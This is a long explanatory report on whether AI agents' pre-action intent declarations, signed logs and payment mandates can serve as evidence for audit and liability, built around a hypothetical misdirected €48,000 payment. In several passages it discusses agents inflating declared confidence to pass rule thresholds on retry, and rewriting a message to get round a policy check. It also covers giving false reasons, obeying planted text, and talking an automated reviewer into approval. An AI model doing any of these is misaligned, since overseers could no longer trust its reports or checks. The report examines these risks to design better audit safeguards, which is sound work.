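# AI Agents' Declared-Intent Records as Evidence for Audit and Liability

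## What a declared-intent record is and what it is meant to prove

A declared-intent record is a machine-readable entry that an AI agent makes before it acts. It states what the agent is about to do, why, how confident the agent is or how risky the action is, and who approved it. Supporters expect these records to help auditors, regulators and courts work out why an automated system did something and who should answer for it.

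An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which reads an instruction and produces text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, for instance by sending an email, querying a database or making a payment. This request, known as a tool call, names the tool and supplies details such as a recipient and an amount. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next request, and so on until the task ends. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and answers for its use (EU law uses the word "deployer"). Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which a user can ignore, a wrong tool call has usually changed something in the outside world before anyone notices.

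Operators can already keep an action log, a list of the tool calls that an agent made and their results. Sato (2026) writes in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, a draft internet standard, that such logs "record what happened, not why". A transfer to the wrong bank account looks the same in an action log whether the agent followed a manager's instruction, misread an invoice or obeyed a sentence that a criminal had planted in an email. An investigator has to reconstruct the reason from whatever evidence survives. Sato proposes that the agent commit its reason to a protected log before acting, and claims: "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not." (A statement is rebuttable if the other side may still disprove it.) Yet Sato also concedes that the record holds the agent's declared intent and does not verify it. This is hard to reconcile with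 the earlier claim, because if a committed reason can be false, somebody can try to disprove it.

### From visibility to auditability

The idea grew out of a broader call for information about agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that governments and the public needed to know where, why, how and by whom agents were being used. It examined three measures: identifiers that mark an agent's involvement in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs for "post-incident attribution and forensics". The logs could cover tool use, internal reasoning, self-critique and memory management. AutoGPT, an early agent framework, already produced some of this material by having a language model write out its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan before each action.

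Chan and colleagues distinguished visibility from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system generated a particular output. They also warned that if agents take over a large part of what people do, information about the agents comes close to being information about their users, so they wanted the amount of data collected to depend on the risk of the activity. That concern applies with some force to records of intent, since the reason for a payment or an email will often reveal more about a person than the fact that it was made or sent.

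Intent appeared as a topic in its own right in February 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie those actions back to a human authorisation. The paper set no requirements on these points. Its description of what the project might explore under logging mentions actions, data and outcomes but not intent.

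By mid-2026 there was broad agreement that agents should be auditable. A scientific meeting in Singapore that May led to a consensus report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Operators should protect the logs against tampering. The principle covers reasons as well as actions, but it does not include a separate statement before each action, which a declared-intent record would add. The contributors also consider methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures to be at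 an early stage.

### A payment to the wrong account

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' bills. The company owes one supplier €48,000 on a genuine invoice, number 1187. A fraudster posing as the supplier emails new bank details, which replace the real ones in the agent's data. Before paying, the agent writes a declaration that gives its goal as "pay approved invoice 1187", its basis as an instruction and its confidence as 0.93. A manager sees a summary screen with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, and clicks to approve. The agent then sends the money to the fraudster's account.

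Nothing in the declaration is plainly false. Invoice 1187 existed, the company had approved it, and the agent's instructions were to pay it. The error was in the account number, which appeared neither in the declaration nor on the manager's screen.

The confidence figure is also less informative than it looks. If the agent's figures are well calibrated, meaning they match how often it is right, about seven in every hundred payments declared at 0.93 will be mistakes, so one bad payment does not show that the figure was wrong. It is also unclear whether the 0.93 referred to the invoice, the amount, the account, or all of them together. A lawyer for the other side could even use the figure against the company, because a 7 per cent chance of losing €48,000 is an expected loss of €3,360 and the company went ahead without phoning the supplier.

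### Four things that are easy to confuse

The payment leaves up to four pieces of text. They may be stored in the same database, but they have different writers and support different conclusions.

| | Who or what writes it | In the payment case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The agent's software, or the system that carries out the action | €48,000 sent, with time and account number | Why the payment went there |
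| Reasoning trace | The model, while it works | Text matching the invoice to an order and looking up the supplier's bank details | Whether this text reflects what produced the payment |
| Declaration | The agent, before it pays | Goal, instruction as basis, confidence 0.93 | Whether the stated basis is the real one |
| Approval | A person, through an approval screen or an authorisation server | The manager's click | What the manager saw and understood |

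An action log can record an action without enough detail for anyone to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. It also gives a hypothetical example of an agent that triggers a policy check when it tries to send an email, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who has only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or tried to get round it.

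The reasoning trace and the declaration are more closely related, because the same model usually writes both. A trace (also called a chain of thought) is working text, which may be long and messy, that helps the model reach an answer, while a declaration is short, follows a fixed format and is written for a later reader. In the payment case, the trace might mention that the bank details were new while the declaration leaves this out, and an investigator with both texts could spot the omission. But agreement between them would be only weak evidence that either is accurate, since both can contain the same mistake. Only experiments on the faithfulness of such text can show how closely either one matches what drove the behaviour.

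A declared-intent record may have a field for the approver's name. If the agent fills in that field, the entry is only the agent's claim that someone approved. A grant is better evidence. It is a permission issued by a separate authorisation server, and an auditor can check it without relying on the agent's own log. Even a valid grant does not show what the approver understood from the summary screen.

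### Audit findings and liability findings

An audit finding states whether an action met a stated policy. Nian and colleagues divide the work into five questions: what the agent did, under what circumstances, whether the action kept to the policy, who or what was responsible for it, and how far the records should be trusted. For rules that a machine can check, they allow three results, which are that the action complied, that it violated the policy, or that compliance is undecidable from the record. They prove that if a policy depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains that field, the auditor cannot decide compliance, however many other events are in the log.

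Suppose the company in the payment case has two rules. A manager must approve every payment above €10,000, and someone must telephone a supplier to confirm any change of bank details. The manager's click satisfies the first rule. But if the record has no fields for changes to bank details or for calls, an auditor can't tell from it whether the company followed the second, and a longer statement of the agent's reasons would not help.

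A liability finding, by contrast, determines who must answer for the harm, usually by paying for it. That depends on contracts, duties of care, what caused the loss and who could have prevented it. The company may owe the supplier €48,000 even if it followed all its own rules, and if it did break one, say by paying outside office hours, that may have made no difference to the loss. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore confines audit verdicts to stated policies and leaves legal compliance and responsibility as "separate judgments".

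When Nian and colleagues write about assigning responsibility, they mean recovering a chain that may run from a user through an agent and a tool to an outside service. This chain identifies who or what took part in an action, but a court would still have to decide which of the people and companies along it bears the loss. In the payment case, the candidates include the company, the manager, the vendor of the agent software, the bank and a fraudster who may never be found.

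### Hashes, signatures and the burden of proof

Two techniques, hashes and hash chains, provide most of a record's protection. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit of an account number in the file gives a quite different one, so comparing hashes shows whether the file has changed. In a hash chain, each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute the hashes in all the later ones to hide the change.

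A digital signature adds a private key, a long secret number that only the signer should hold. The signer uses it to compute a code for one particular file, and anyone can check that code with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this content. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. At the signed level, an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

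None of this shows whether an entry is true. The signature on "pay approved invoice 1187" would be valid even if no such invoice existed, and the time in a signed entry comes from the signer's clock, which may be wrong. Signatures also don't show that the record is complete, because they cover only the events someone recorded.

The party that carries the burden of proof on a point loses on that point if the evidence doesn't settle it. In civil cases this is usually the party making the claim. If the company sues the software vendor for its €48,000, and nobody can establish why the agent used the new account, the company will normally lose. A rebuttable presumption can reverse this position. It is a conclusion that the law draws from a given fact unless the other side disproves it. If the law presumed that signed agent records are accurate, the company would only have to produce the record,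 and the vendor would have to bring evidence against it. Courts also distinguish admissibility, which is whether they may consider an item of evidence, from weight, which is how much that item counts.

### The argument in six premises

The case for using declared-intent records to establish responsibility depends on six premises:

1. The agent made the record before it acted.
2. The record is intact and complete.
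3. The approval covers this act.
4. The stated reasons are the real ones.
5. Those reasons matter in law.
6. A court will admit the record and give it weight.

The payment case raises problems for several of them. The declaration may well have come before the payment, in a log that nobody altered afterwards, but a record that begins with the declaration omits the earlier fraudulent email that explains the loss. The manager approved an invoice number and an amount, and it is debatable whether that approval covers an account number the screen did not display. The agent gave an instruction as its basis, which explains why it paid invoice 1187 but not why it paid into that account. It is also unclear whose intent a court would look for.

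Not every user of the record needs all six premises. An auditor who checks a company rule that each payment must have a prior declaration and a manager's approval needs only the premises on timing, integrity and approval. A claimant who wants to show that the company knowingly ran a risk needs the stated reasons to be real and the law to attach consequences to them. A well-protected action log and an approval that an outsider can check would already show what the agent did and what the manager authorised. The declaration adds the reason, so in a contested case most of its extra value as evidence depends on the fourth and fifth premises, that the stated reasons are real and that they matter in law.

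## What the agent declares before it acts

The most detailed format for such a declaration is Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Sato submitted it as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Sato published draft 04 on 10 June 2026 and draft 05, which seems to be the latest, on 30 June. Each draft expires six months after publication. Draft 04 explains the fields more fully and has the longer worked example, while draft 05 changes several rules that affect what the record can prove.

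### How a declaration enters the log

Sato places an enforcement component between the agent and its tools. This software checks and records each action, then allows or refuses it. To act, the agent sends the component a single request containing the action's name (such as "ProcessPayment"), a credential showing what the agent may do, and the declaration. The component rejects any request without a declaration, so an agent that can reach its tools only through the component must submit a declaration before it can act.

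Some of the required fields are identifiers, which tie the declaration to a session, a credential, a numbered step and the object that the agent wants to change. The agent's account of itself is in four others:

- the goal, in up to 500 characters
- the reasoning basis, which consists of a category and an explanation of up to 1,000 characters
- the confidence, a number from 0 to 1 for how sure the agent is that the action is appropriate
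- the urgency of human review, which can be none, recommended or required ("required" holds the action until a person decides, even if the operator's rules would have allowed it)

Sato defines six categories of reasoning basis. RULE_BASED means the agent applied a fixed rule, INFERENCE means it used its own judgement, and INSTRUCTION means a person or a higher-ranking agent told it to act. UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION covers actions that gather information, such as a database lookup, and MISSION_STAGE covers moving a longer task to its next stage. RETRY_CONTINUATION covers a new attempt after a refusal or failure, for which the agent has to explain what went wrong, what has changed and why it expects a different result.

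For the €48,000 payment, the agent would choose INSTRUCTION and cite the credential or session the instruction came from, which an auditor could look up. But the agent had also wrongly inferred that the account in its data belonged to the supplier. Because the format allows only one category per action, the record would show the genuine instruction but not the inference, unless the agent happened to mention it in the explanation.

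The record has no dedicated field for the payee, the amount, or the approver's name. An operator could put the payee and amount in an optional free-form field, which the component stores without interpreting. After a person approves an action, the agent cites that decision's reference number in its explanation.

The component checks that the declaration has the right form, signs it, and writes it to the log with the agent's timestamp and the component's own time of receipt. It applies the operator's rules only after logging the declaration. If the rules allow the action, three more entries follow: the change that the action made, a summary of the result, and a comparison of the action with the declaration. If the rules forbid it, the component records the refusal and a summary. The declaration stays in the log either way, so an auditor can see what the agent tried to do as well as what it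 did.

### Rules that depend on the declaration

The operator's rules can use the declaration because it arrives before the decision. Sato's examples are written in Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. One rule allows a payment only if the reasoning basis is INSTRUCTION. Another lets an agent close a booking only at a confidence of 0.8 or more. A third refuses any action that the component has already refused three times in the same session. The component takes that count from the log and ignores any figure the agent supplies.

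These rules work on categories and numbers. Sato's list of fields that the component must pass to them leaves out the written goal and the explanation. If an agent wrote "supplier sent new bank details by email this morning", the rule would still receive only the category INSTRUCTION and the number 0.93.

The declaration is also used to get permission, which can make it less reliable as evidence. If a payment goes through only when the agent reports an instruction or a high enough confidence, then the agent, or a criminal who has hijacked it, has a reason to report one. Draft 05 makes this easier because, when the component refuses an action, it has to tell the agent which fields of the declaration would have led to permission if their values had been different. The sample guidance mentions a required confidence of "0.75 or above". An agent that failed at 0.60 could ask again at 0.75 with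 no new information, and the higher figure would be poor evidence of how sure the agent was. A careful auditor might notice, since the log would hold both figures and a retry has to explain what changed.

To address inflated confidence, Sato requires that operators not grant an agent extra powers based only on the confidence it declares, and that the guidance to agents not reveal the thresholds in the rules. The second requirement is hard to reconcile with the sample guidance.

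### Nine entries for one payment

Draft 04 includes a worked example in which an agent attempts a payment too large for it to make alone. The resulting log has nine entries.

| Attempt | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declaration | Basis: inference. Human review: none |
| 1 | Refusal | The operator's rules do not allow the payment |
| 1 | Result | Denied |
| 2 | Declaration | Basis: retry. Human review: required, because the amount is above the agent's limit |
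| 2 | Result | Waiting for a person |
| 3 | Declaration | Basis: instruction. Cites the person's approval |
| 3 | Change of state | Payment pending becomes payment processed |
| 3 | Result | Permitted |
| 3 | Comparison | Matched |

An ordinary action log might show one completed payment, while the longer trail also shows the first attempt, the refusal and the request for approval. That would help with cases like the rewritten email Nian and colleagues described.

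The nine entries do not include the person's decision. The result of the second attempt refers to it, and Sato leaves its format to a separate draft on human escalation. The stated basis also changes from inference to instruction, although the payment is the same and was the agent's idea. Someone who quoted only the last declaration could lead a court to think that a person had ordered the payment, when the person had only agreed to it, so an auditor has to read the three declarations together.

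Draft 05 replaces this example with two short ones. One has four entries for an action that the rules allow, and the other has three entries for an action that they prohibit.

### What the commitment check compares

After each completed action, the component runs a check that Sato calls commitment verification and describes as verifying that "the agent's actual action matches its declared intent". The check compares the name of the declared action with the name of the action taken, character by character. It does not check the goal, the explanation, the payee or the amount.

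The log would therefore gain a signed entry marking the €48,000 payment to a fraudster as "matched", because the agent declared "ProcessPayment" and then carried out a "ProcessPayment" action. The result would be the same if the agent had named the supplier in its goal and then deliberately paid someone else, so "matched" does not show that the agent did what it had promised.

Sato could extend the comparison to the account number and the amount. That would catch an agent that declared one account and paid another, but not this fraud, because the agent would have declared the new account number and then paid into it. To catch the fraud, the company needed to compare the number with a source the fraudster had not touched, such as the supplier's earlier invoices. Declaring the account number would still have helped an investigator, and perhaps the manager if the approval screen had displayed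 it.

The check can detect a narrower range of faults. Sato lists a software error, an attacker who takes control of the agent after it submits its declaration, and an agent that exploits the short gap between declaring and acting. All three produce the same finding, so a person has to work out which one occurred. In draft 04, a mismatch triggers a critical alert and suspends the session until someone intervenes. Draft 05 requires only a warning and adds a "partial match" for when one name is a more general version of the other.

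### Default confidence and hidden declarations

Some simple agents cannot describe their own reasoning, so Sato allows them a "thin" declaration. In draft 04, this declaration contains identifiers, a timestamp and the name of the action. The component fills in the rest with a placeholder for the goal, "UNSPECIFIED" for the basis, "NONE" for the urgency of human review and 0.5 for the confidence.

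The 0.5 is a default that the agent never stated. The declaration's entry is labelled as thin, but the result summary repeats the figure, and the only hint there is the word "UNSPECIFIED" in another field. In a dispute over the €48,000, someone could read the 0.5 as evidence that the company allowed a payment its own agent had rated at even odds, with an expected loss of €24,000. Such defaults would also distort calibration statistics.

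In Sato's design, a rule's condition fails if it needs a field that a thin declaration lacks. The component then refuses the action, so an agent cannot avoid a confidence threshold by omitting the figure. An operator can also ban thin declarations for particular types of action. Draft 05 no longer mentions the 0.5 default, and its result entry has no confidence field.

Draft 05 also introduces a test of whether an agent's confidence figures are reliable. Over a window of at least ten declarations, the component divides the number of refusals and referrals to a person by the number of declarations with a confidence of 0.80 or above. It records a warning if the ratio exceeds 0.40. Sato interprets this as more than 40 per cent of the confident declarations ending in refusal or referral, but the formula counts refusals and referrals at every confidence level. If an agent makes two declarations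 at 0.9 and eight at 0.5, and the component refuses only one of the eight and refers none, the ratio is 1/2. The component then records a warning even though it accepted both confident declarations.

A more serious problem is that the test counts an action as a success if the rules permitted it. Measuring calibration requires knowing how the actions turned out. The rules permitted the €48,000 payment, and the agent's confidence was 0.93, so the test would count the payment in the agent's favour.

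Draft 04 also has a flag, audit_accessible, that controls who can read a declaration. It is true by default. If it is false, ordinary auditors ("Audit Principals") do not receive the declaration when they query the log, but the component's internal audit functions and "Verified External Auditors" still have access. A companion draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), defines the categories of auditor and a package of records for regulators.

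An operator may have a good reason to restrict access, such as a confidential deal, and under draft 04 it must document the restriction in the session's audit record. But the flag is part of the object the agent submits, and the checks Sato prescribes do not cover who set it. Draft 05 still lists the flag as a field but drops the explanation and the duty to document its use.

### Committing to a reason in advance

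In the introduction to draft 04, Sato claims that the design makes "ex-post fabrication of intent structurally impossible within a conforming implementation". In a later section, titled "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", Sato concedes that a compromised or hostile agent may misdescribe its reasoning. The two statements are compatible if the first is only about timing. Nobody can add a reason after the event, provided that the component works as specified and the operator cannot bypass it. Sato sets three levels of protection, from a software library inside the agent's own program to specialised hardware. The record can still contain a reason that was false when the agent wrote it, even though it is signed and dated.

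Sato replies that an early record still creates accountability, because an agent that acts against its declaration leaves an inconsistency for auditors to find. This argument has some merit. If an agent gives UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION as its basis and then deletes a file, the log contains a contradiction, and nobody can later replace the stated basis with a better one. An early record also constrains the operator. A company that tells a court its agent relied on a telephone confirmation will have to explain why the agent cited only an instruction in its declaration.

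However, the argument works only when the action visibly conflicts with the stated reason. An agent might pay an invoice because it is following a real instruction, has misread the data, or is obeying a criminal's hidden text. If it gives a false reason that fits the action, there is no inconsistency to find. Sato adds that the commitment check finds inconsistencies automatically, but it can do so only when they show up in the action's name.

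Draft 05 adds a step that draws on a source other than the agent. Before a session starts, the agent submits the outcome it expects, along with the credential of a person or operator who authorises it. The component checks that this outcome exists for the type of object and is within the agent's scope, then signs it. For Class 3 agents, the component must reject any declaration that does not refer to a signed outcome. If the operator supplies only a request in ordinary language, the component derives the outcome from it and also stores the request. Investigators could then compare what a person asked for with what the agent declared. In the payment case, however, the expected outcome would be a paid invoice, and the payment to the fraudster would still satisfy it.

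### Two designs that ask less of the agent

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general log format in which intent plays a much smaller part. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's status page lists the first version as an individual draft, like Sato's. Each record has a phase field showing whether the recording software wrote it before, during or after the action. The format requires a record in advance for decisions to refuse an action or refer it to a person. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one for every payment, every change to an outside system and every delegation to another agent, followed by a second record of the outcome. In other systems an operator may log a payment only afterwards, but Sharif points out that such a record cannot prove that any policy check came first.

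Sharif's format has no field for a goal. A decision record has optional fields for a confidence value, a risk score and the number of alternatives the agent considered. It can also include a hash of the agent's reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Records of tool calls likewise hold only a hash of the parameters. Sharif uses hashes for privacy and lets operators keep the originals in a separate system. An auditor can use the reasoning hash only if the operator has kept the text, because the reasoning can't be recovered from the hash's 64 characters.

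Sharif gives an example in which an agent sends £500 in a session lasting 1.21 seconds. Six records cover the start of the session, a sanctions check, its clear result, the decision, the payment and the close. The decision record gives a confidence of 0.97, a risk score of 0.12 and the number of alternatives, two, and cites a payment policy. It does not state why the agent made the payment or what the alternatives were. The payee appears only inside the hash of the payment parameters, if at all. A gateway separate from the agent writes these records, as Sharif recommends at the higher trust levels. The gateway can observe the payment directly, but it depends on the agent for the risk score.

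*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) leaves out the agent's reasons. The authorisation point, the system that allows or refuses an action, signs a record of every decision, including refusals. B argues that action logs miss cases where an agent has permission to act but does nothing. B also reports that people need records of refusals more often than any others, yet keep them least often.

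B's draft, which dates from 13 August 2026 and expires on 14 February 2027, sets out principles for evidence and does not define a list of fields. Each record, or the rules that govern it, must disclose four things:

- whether the signature dates from the decision or from a later retrieval
- what shows that the decision came before the action, and whether that evidence comes from the record's own producer
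- whether the system that makes the decision also enforces it
- what rule any deadline follows from, so that nobody can invent a convenient one afterwards

Much of the draft concerns the difference between correspondence and precedence. Suppose the company's authorisation point has a record allowing the €48,000 payment, and the bank has a record of the transfer. If the two records agree on the amount and the account, they correspond, but this does not establish precedence, because the company could have created its record after the money left.

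To prove that permission came before a transfer, the authorisation point can generate an unpredictable code when it gives permission, and the bank can refuse any transfer without it. If the bank's record contains the code, the permission must have come first. The code must expire and work only once, or one old permission could cover many later payments. Alternatively, the company and the bank can both obtain independent timestamps. Where neither method is available, B requires the record to state that it shows only that the permission and the transfer correspond, not which came first.

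This distinction also limits Sato's log. The entries are in the right order for actions that only the enforcement component can trigger. If the agent also has a browser and the company's banking password, it can make a payment without declaring it, and the log won't record the payment. B accepts the same limit, writing that the model "says nothing about systems that never ask".

| | Sato, draft 04 | Sharif | B |
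|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what writes the record | The agent writes the declaration; the enforcement component signs and stores it | The agent, or separate software at higher trust levels | The authorisation point |
| Goal | Required text | No field | No field |
| Reason | Required category and text | Optional hash; optional reference to a policy | No field |
| Confidence or risk | Required confidence, except in thin declarations | Both optional | No field |
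| Payee and amount | Optional free-form data | Hash of the payment parameters | Left to the implementer |
| Human approval | Reference in the agent's text; separate escalation record | Optional records of referrals and overrides | Left to the implementer |
| Time of writing | Before every action | Before refusals and referrals, and before payments in high-risk systems | When the authorisation point decides |

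Only Sato's format records a reason for the action, and the agent supplies that reason. B's record does not include a motive, but it is direct evidence of what the authorisation point decided, and its value does not depend on the agent's honesty. Sharif's hash would be the most useful of the three for tracing the account number, provided somebody kept the original payment request.

### Use in practice

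There is no known deployment or test of Sato's format. Sharif thanks "independent implementers who built production code" for comments on the first version, but does not name them. Cowper (2026), in *IETF Agent Audit Trail*, a post on a vendor's blog, claims that the vendor's product, AgenticRail, aligns with that first version and goes beyond it. Sharif also reports measurements of about 2 milliseconds per signed record, so processing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to deployment. B draws on experience running one authorisation system, which it does not identify. None of the three drafts includes a trial in which investigators tried to explain an incident from the records.

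The IETF may yet develop a common format. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft on the IETF's website, lists intent, delegation, authorisation and execution as the four things an audit has to link. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposed working group's request for an IETF session, lists a data model for records as work still to do. Under open-source projects that implement the idea, it names only "potentially logging frameworks like OpenTelemetry".

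## Proof that a person authorised the action

When a declaration in Sato's format cites a manager's approval, the citation is still the agent's account of what the manager decided. Here, "approval" means a record of what a user or manager wanted, which that person creates through a system the agent does not control.

The payments industry has developed this kind of record furthest, because shopping agents already make purchases that cardholders may later dispute.

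### How AP2 records a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for purchases by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates, which are signed statements of what a user allows an agent to do. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The companies that handle the payment check the payment mandate, which covers how the agent may pay. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, which ties it to one order.

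The shopping agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that displays the terms and obtains the user's consent. Deterministic software must run this screen without delegating any of the work to a language model. AP2 requires this because it treats the agent as a potential attacker. If a model controlled the screen, a hijacked agent might display one purchase and obtain a signature for another.

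The protocol has two modes. Suppose a user wants a particular pair of shoes. In direct mode, the agent finds them for $94 and the merchant sends it a signed checkout listing the goods and the price. The trusted surface displays this exact checkout, and the user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the service that holds the user's card details. The provider checks the mandate and releases a payment credential. The merchant receives that credential with the checkout mandate, confirms that the checkout is the one it created, and takes the payment. The agent gets a signed receipt for each mandate.

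Autonomous mode is for users who will not be present when the purchase happens. AP2's overview gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent must first state its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it and authenticates. The user signs "open" mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. When the price drops below $100, the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that specific purchase and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider each check the purchase against the limits that apply to them before accepting it.

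In direct mode, the evidence shows that the user approved these shoes at this price. In autonomous mode, the user approved only the limits, and the agent chose within them.

### Checking the mandates in a dispute

If the user later denies having agreed to the purchase, AP2 requires whoever examines the mandates to make five checks:

1. Verify the checkout mandate as the merchant should have done, including any limits the user set.
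2. Recompute the hash of the checkout from the stored copy.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate against the hash of the checkout.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to the closed payment mandate.

If all five succeed, the mandates count under AP2 as evidence of what the user and each of the companies saw. This goes a little further than the checks, which establish that the documents belong together and that nobody has changed them. What the user saw also depends on the software behind the trusted surface (the approval screen). AP2 allows one company to fill several or all of the roles, so the agent's developer may also run that screen. Verifiers may rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential belonging to the user. The signature's value as evidence then depends largely on the provider's assurance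 that the user agreed, and the provider may be a party to the dispute.

The AP2 specification does not cover dispute procedures, how long anyone must keep the mandates, or how an investigator can obtain them. A merchant could delete its checkout mandates after a month without breaching AP2, but it might then have no evidence if a customer complained in the second month.

Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a companion format for the evidence. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes it as a draft at version 0.1. According to the FIDO Alliance, the format combines the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The card issuer signs a credential that ties the user to a card and lasts about a year, as the Legal Context Protocol website explains, and the user signs the limits. Kaushik, the FIDO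 Alliance's chief technology officer, expects banks, card networks and merchants to be able to check this evidence without relying on anyone's private logs. Each can receive only the parts it needs. "Intent" in this format means the user's instructions, but in Sato's it means the agent's stated purpose, and a court could easily confuse the two.

### Who bears the loss on an agent's purchase

Visa has the most explicit rules so far. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, summarises their 24 October 2026 edition. A registered agent provider must obtain the cardholder's consent, put an expiry date on the instructions and buy only within criteria the cardholder set. It must also keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider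 takes, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

These duties are hard to reconcile when an agent ignores the cardholder's criteria, because its provider has broken one rule but another still makes the cardholder responsible. Visa has not set a dispute procedure for agents or explained how the cardholder's bank should weigh the rule in a particular case. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

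Most disputes therefore go through the ordinary chargeback system, in which a bank reverses a card payment after the cardholder complains. Chargeflow describes which party usually loses these disputes.

| Purchase and complaint | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A verified agent used a network token (a substitute for the card number), and the cardholder denies authorising the payment | The cardholder's bank |
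| An agent entered ordinary card details, and the cardholder denies authorising the payment | The merchant, unless a completed authentication check moves the loss to the bank |
| The cardholder accepts that the agent acted but disputes the item, quantity or price | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the mandate and the listing |
| A registered agent made a mistake with an American Express card | American Express protects eligible cardholders; it has not said what merchants absorb |

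The company that runs the agent does not appear in the right-hand column, because no card-network rule makes it liable. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay, takes a similar view: existing rules handle outright fraud reasonably well, but nobody has settled who pays when an agent misreads an order. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would reverse the effect of Visa's rule for those purchases and make the mandate central, since someone would have to establish what the instructions were.

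US law mostly protects the banks. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Credit card users have more room to object, because they can dispute charges for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. For company payments, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold its customer to the payment, even if nobody authorised it. If these rules had applied to the €48,000 transfer, the company would probably have had no claim against its bank, whether or not the manager's click authorised the transfer.

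A mandate is therefore likely to matter most in a dispute between the user and the agent's provider, where Goodwin finds no settled rule. The outcome there depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". A mandate can show what the user said, and a declaration at least gives the agent's version of what it understood.

### When the approval does not fit the act

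Some purchases pass every check and are still clearly not what the user wanted. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's limits but leaves the passenger only an hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition, but the mandate cannot settle this because nobody wrote the condition down.

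Better limits would help, but only if software can test their conditions. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit if they supply a procedure for evaluating each one. A minimum connection time would be easy to express, but AP2's own example of concert tickets "close to the main stage" would be harder unless someone first turned it into a list of seating blocks. Companies have the same difficulty with budgets. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy.

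Here, a declaration could add something to an approval. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, by the software company TinyFish, notes that the dispute system does not yet collect evidence of how an agent interpreted its limits or why it preferred one option to another. If the agent had accurately declared "cheapest fare, connection time not considered", the user would have useful evidence against the provider.

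An approval can also fail because the summary was misleading, as it was in the payment case. Under an AP2-style design, conventional software would have shown the manager the terms to sign, and if these included the account number, the signature would have covered it. That would have proved more than the click did, but not that the account belonged to the supplier.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service, in November 2026. Under its terms, Chargeflow reports, the buyer's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details displayed before checkout, and the service asks again if a key detail changes. On the same principle, the manager approved a payment of €48,000 for invoice 1187 but did not approve the account. A company that wanted to rely on the approval would need to keep a copy of the screen as well as a record of the click. Goodwin similarly advises providers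 to record what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions.

There is some evidence against showing the agent's declaration on the approval screen. It comes from an automated reviewer that the AI company Anthropic built for Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer, a language model, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the developers included the agent's messages and the results from its tools, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. People may respond differently, but a fluent reason for paying invoice 1187 could plausibly draw a manager's attention away from the account number.

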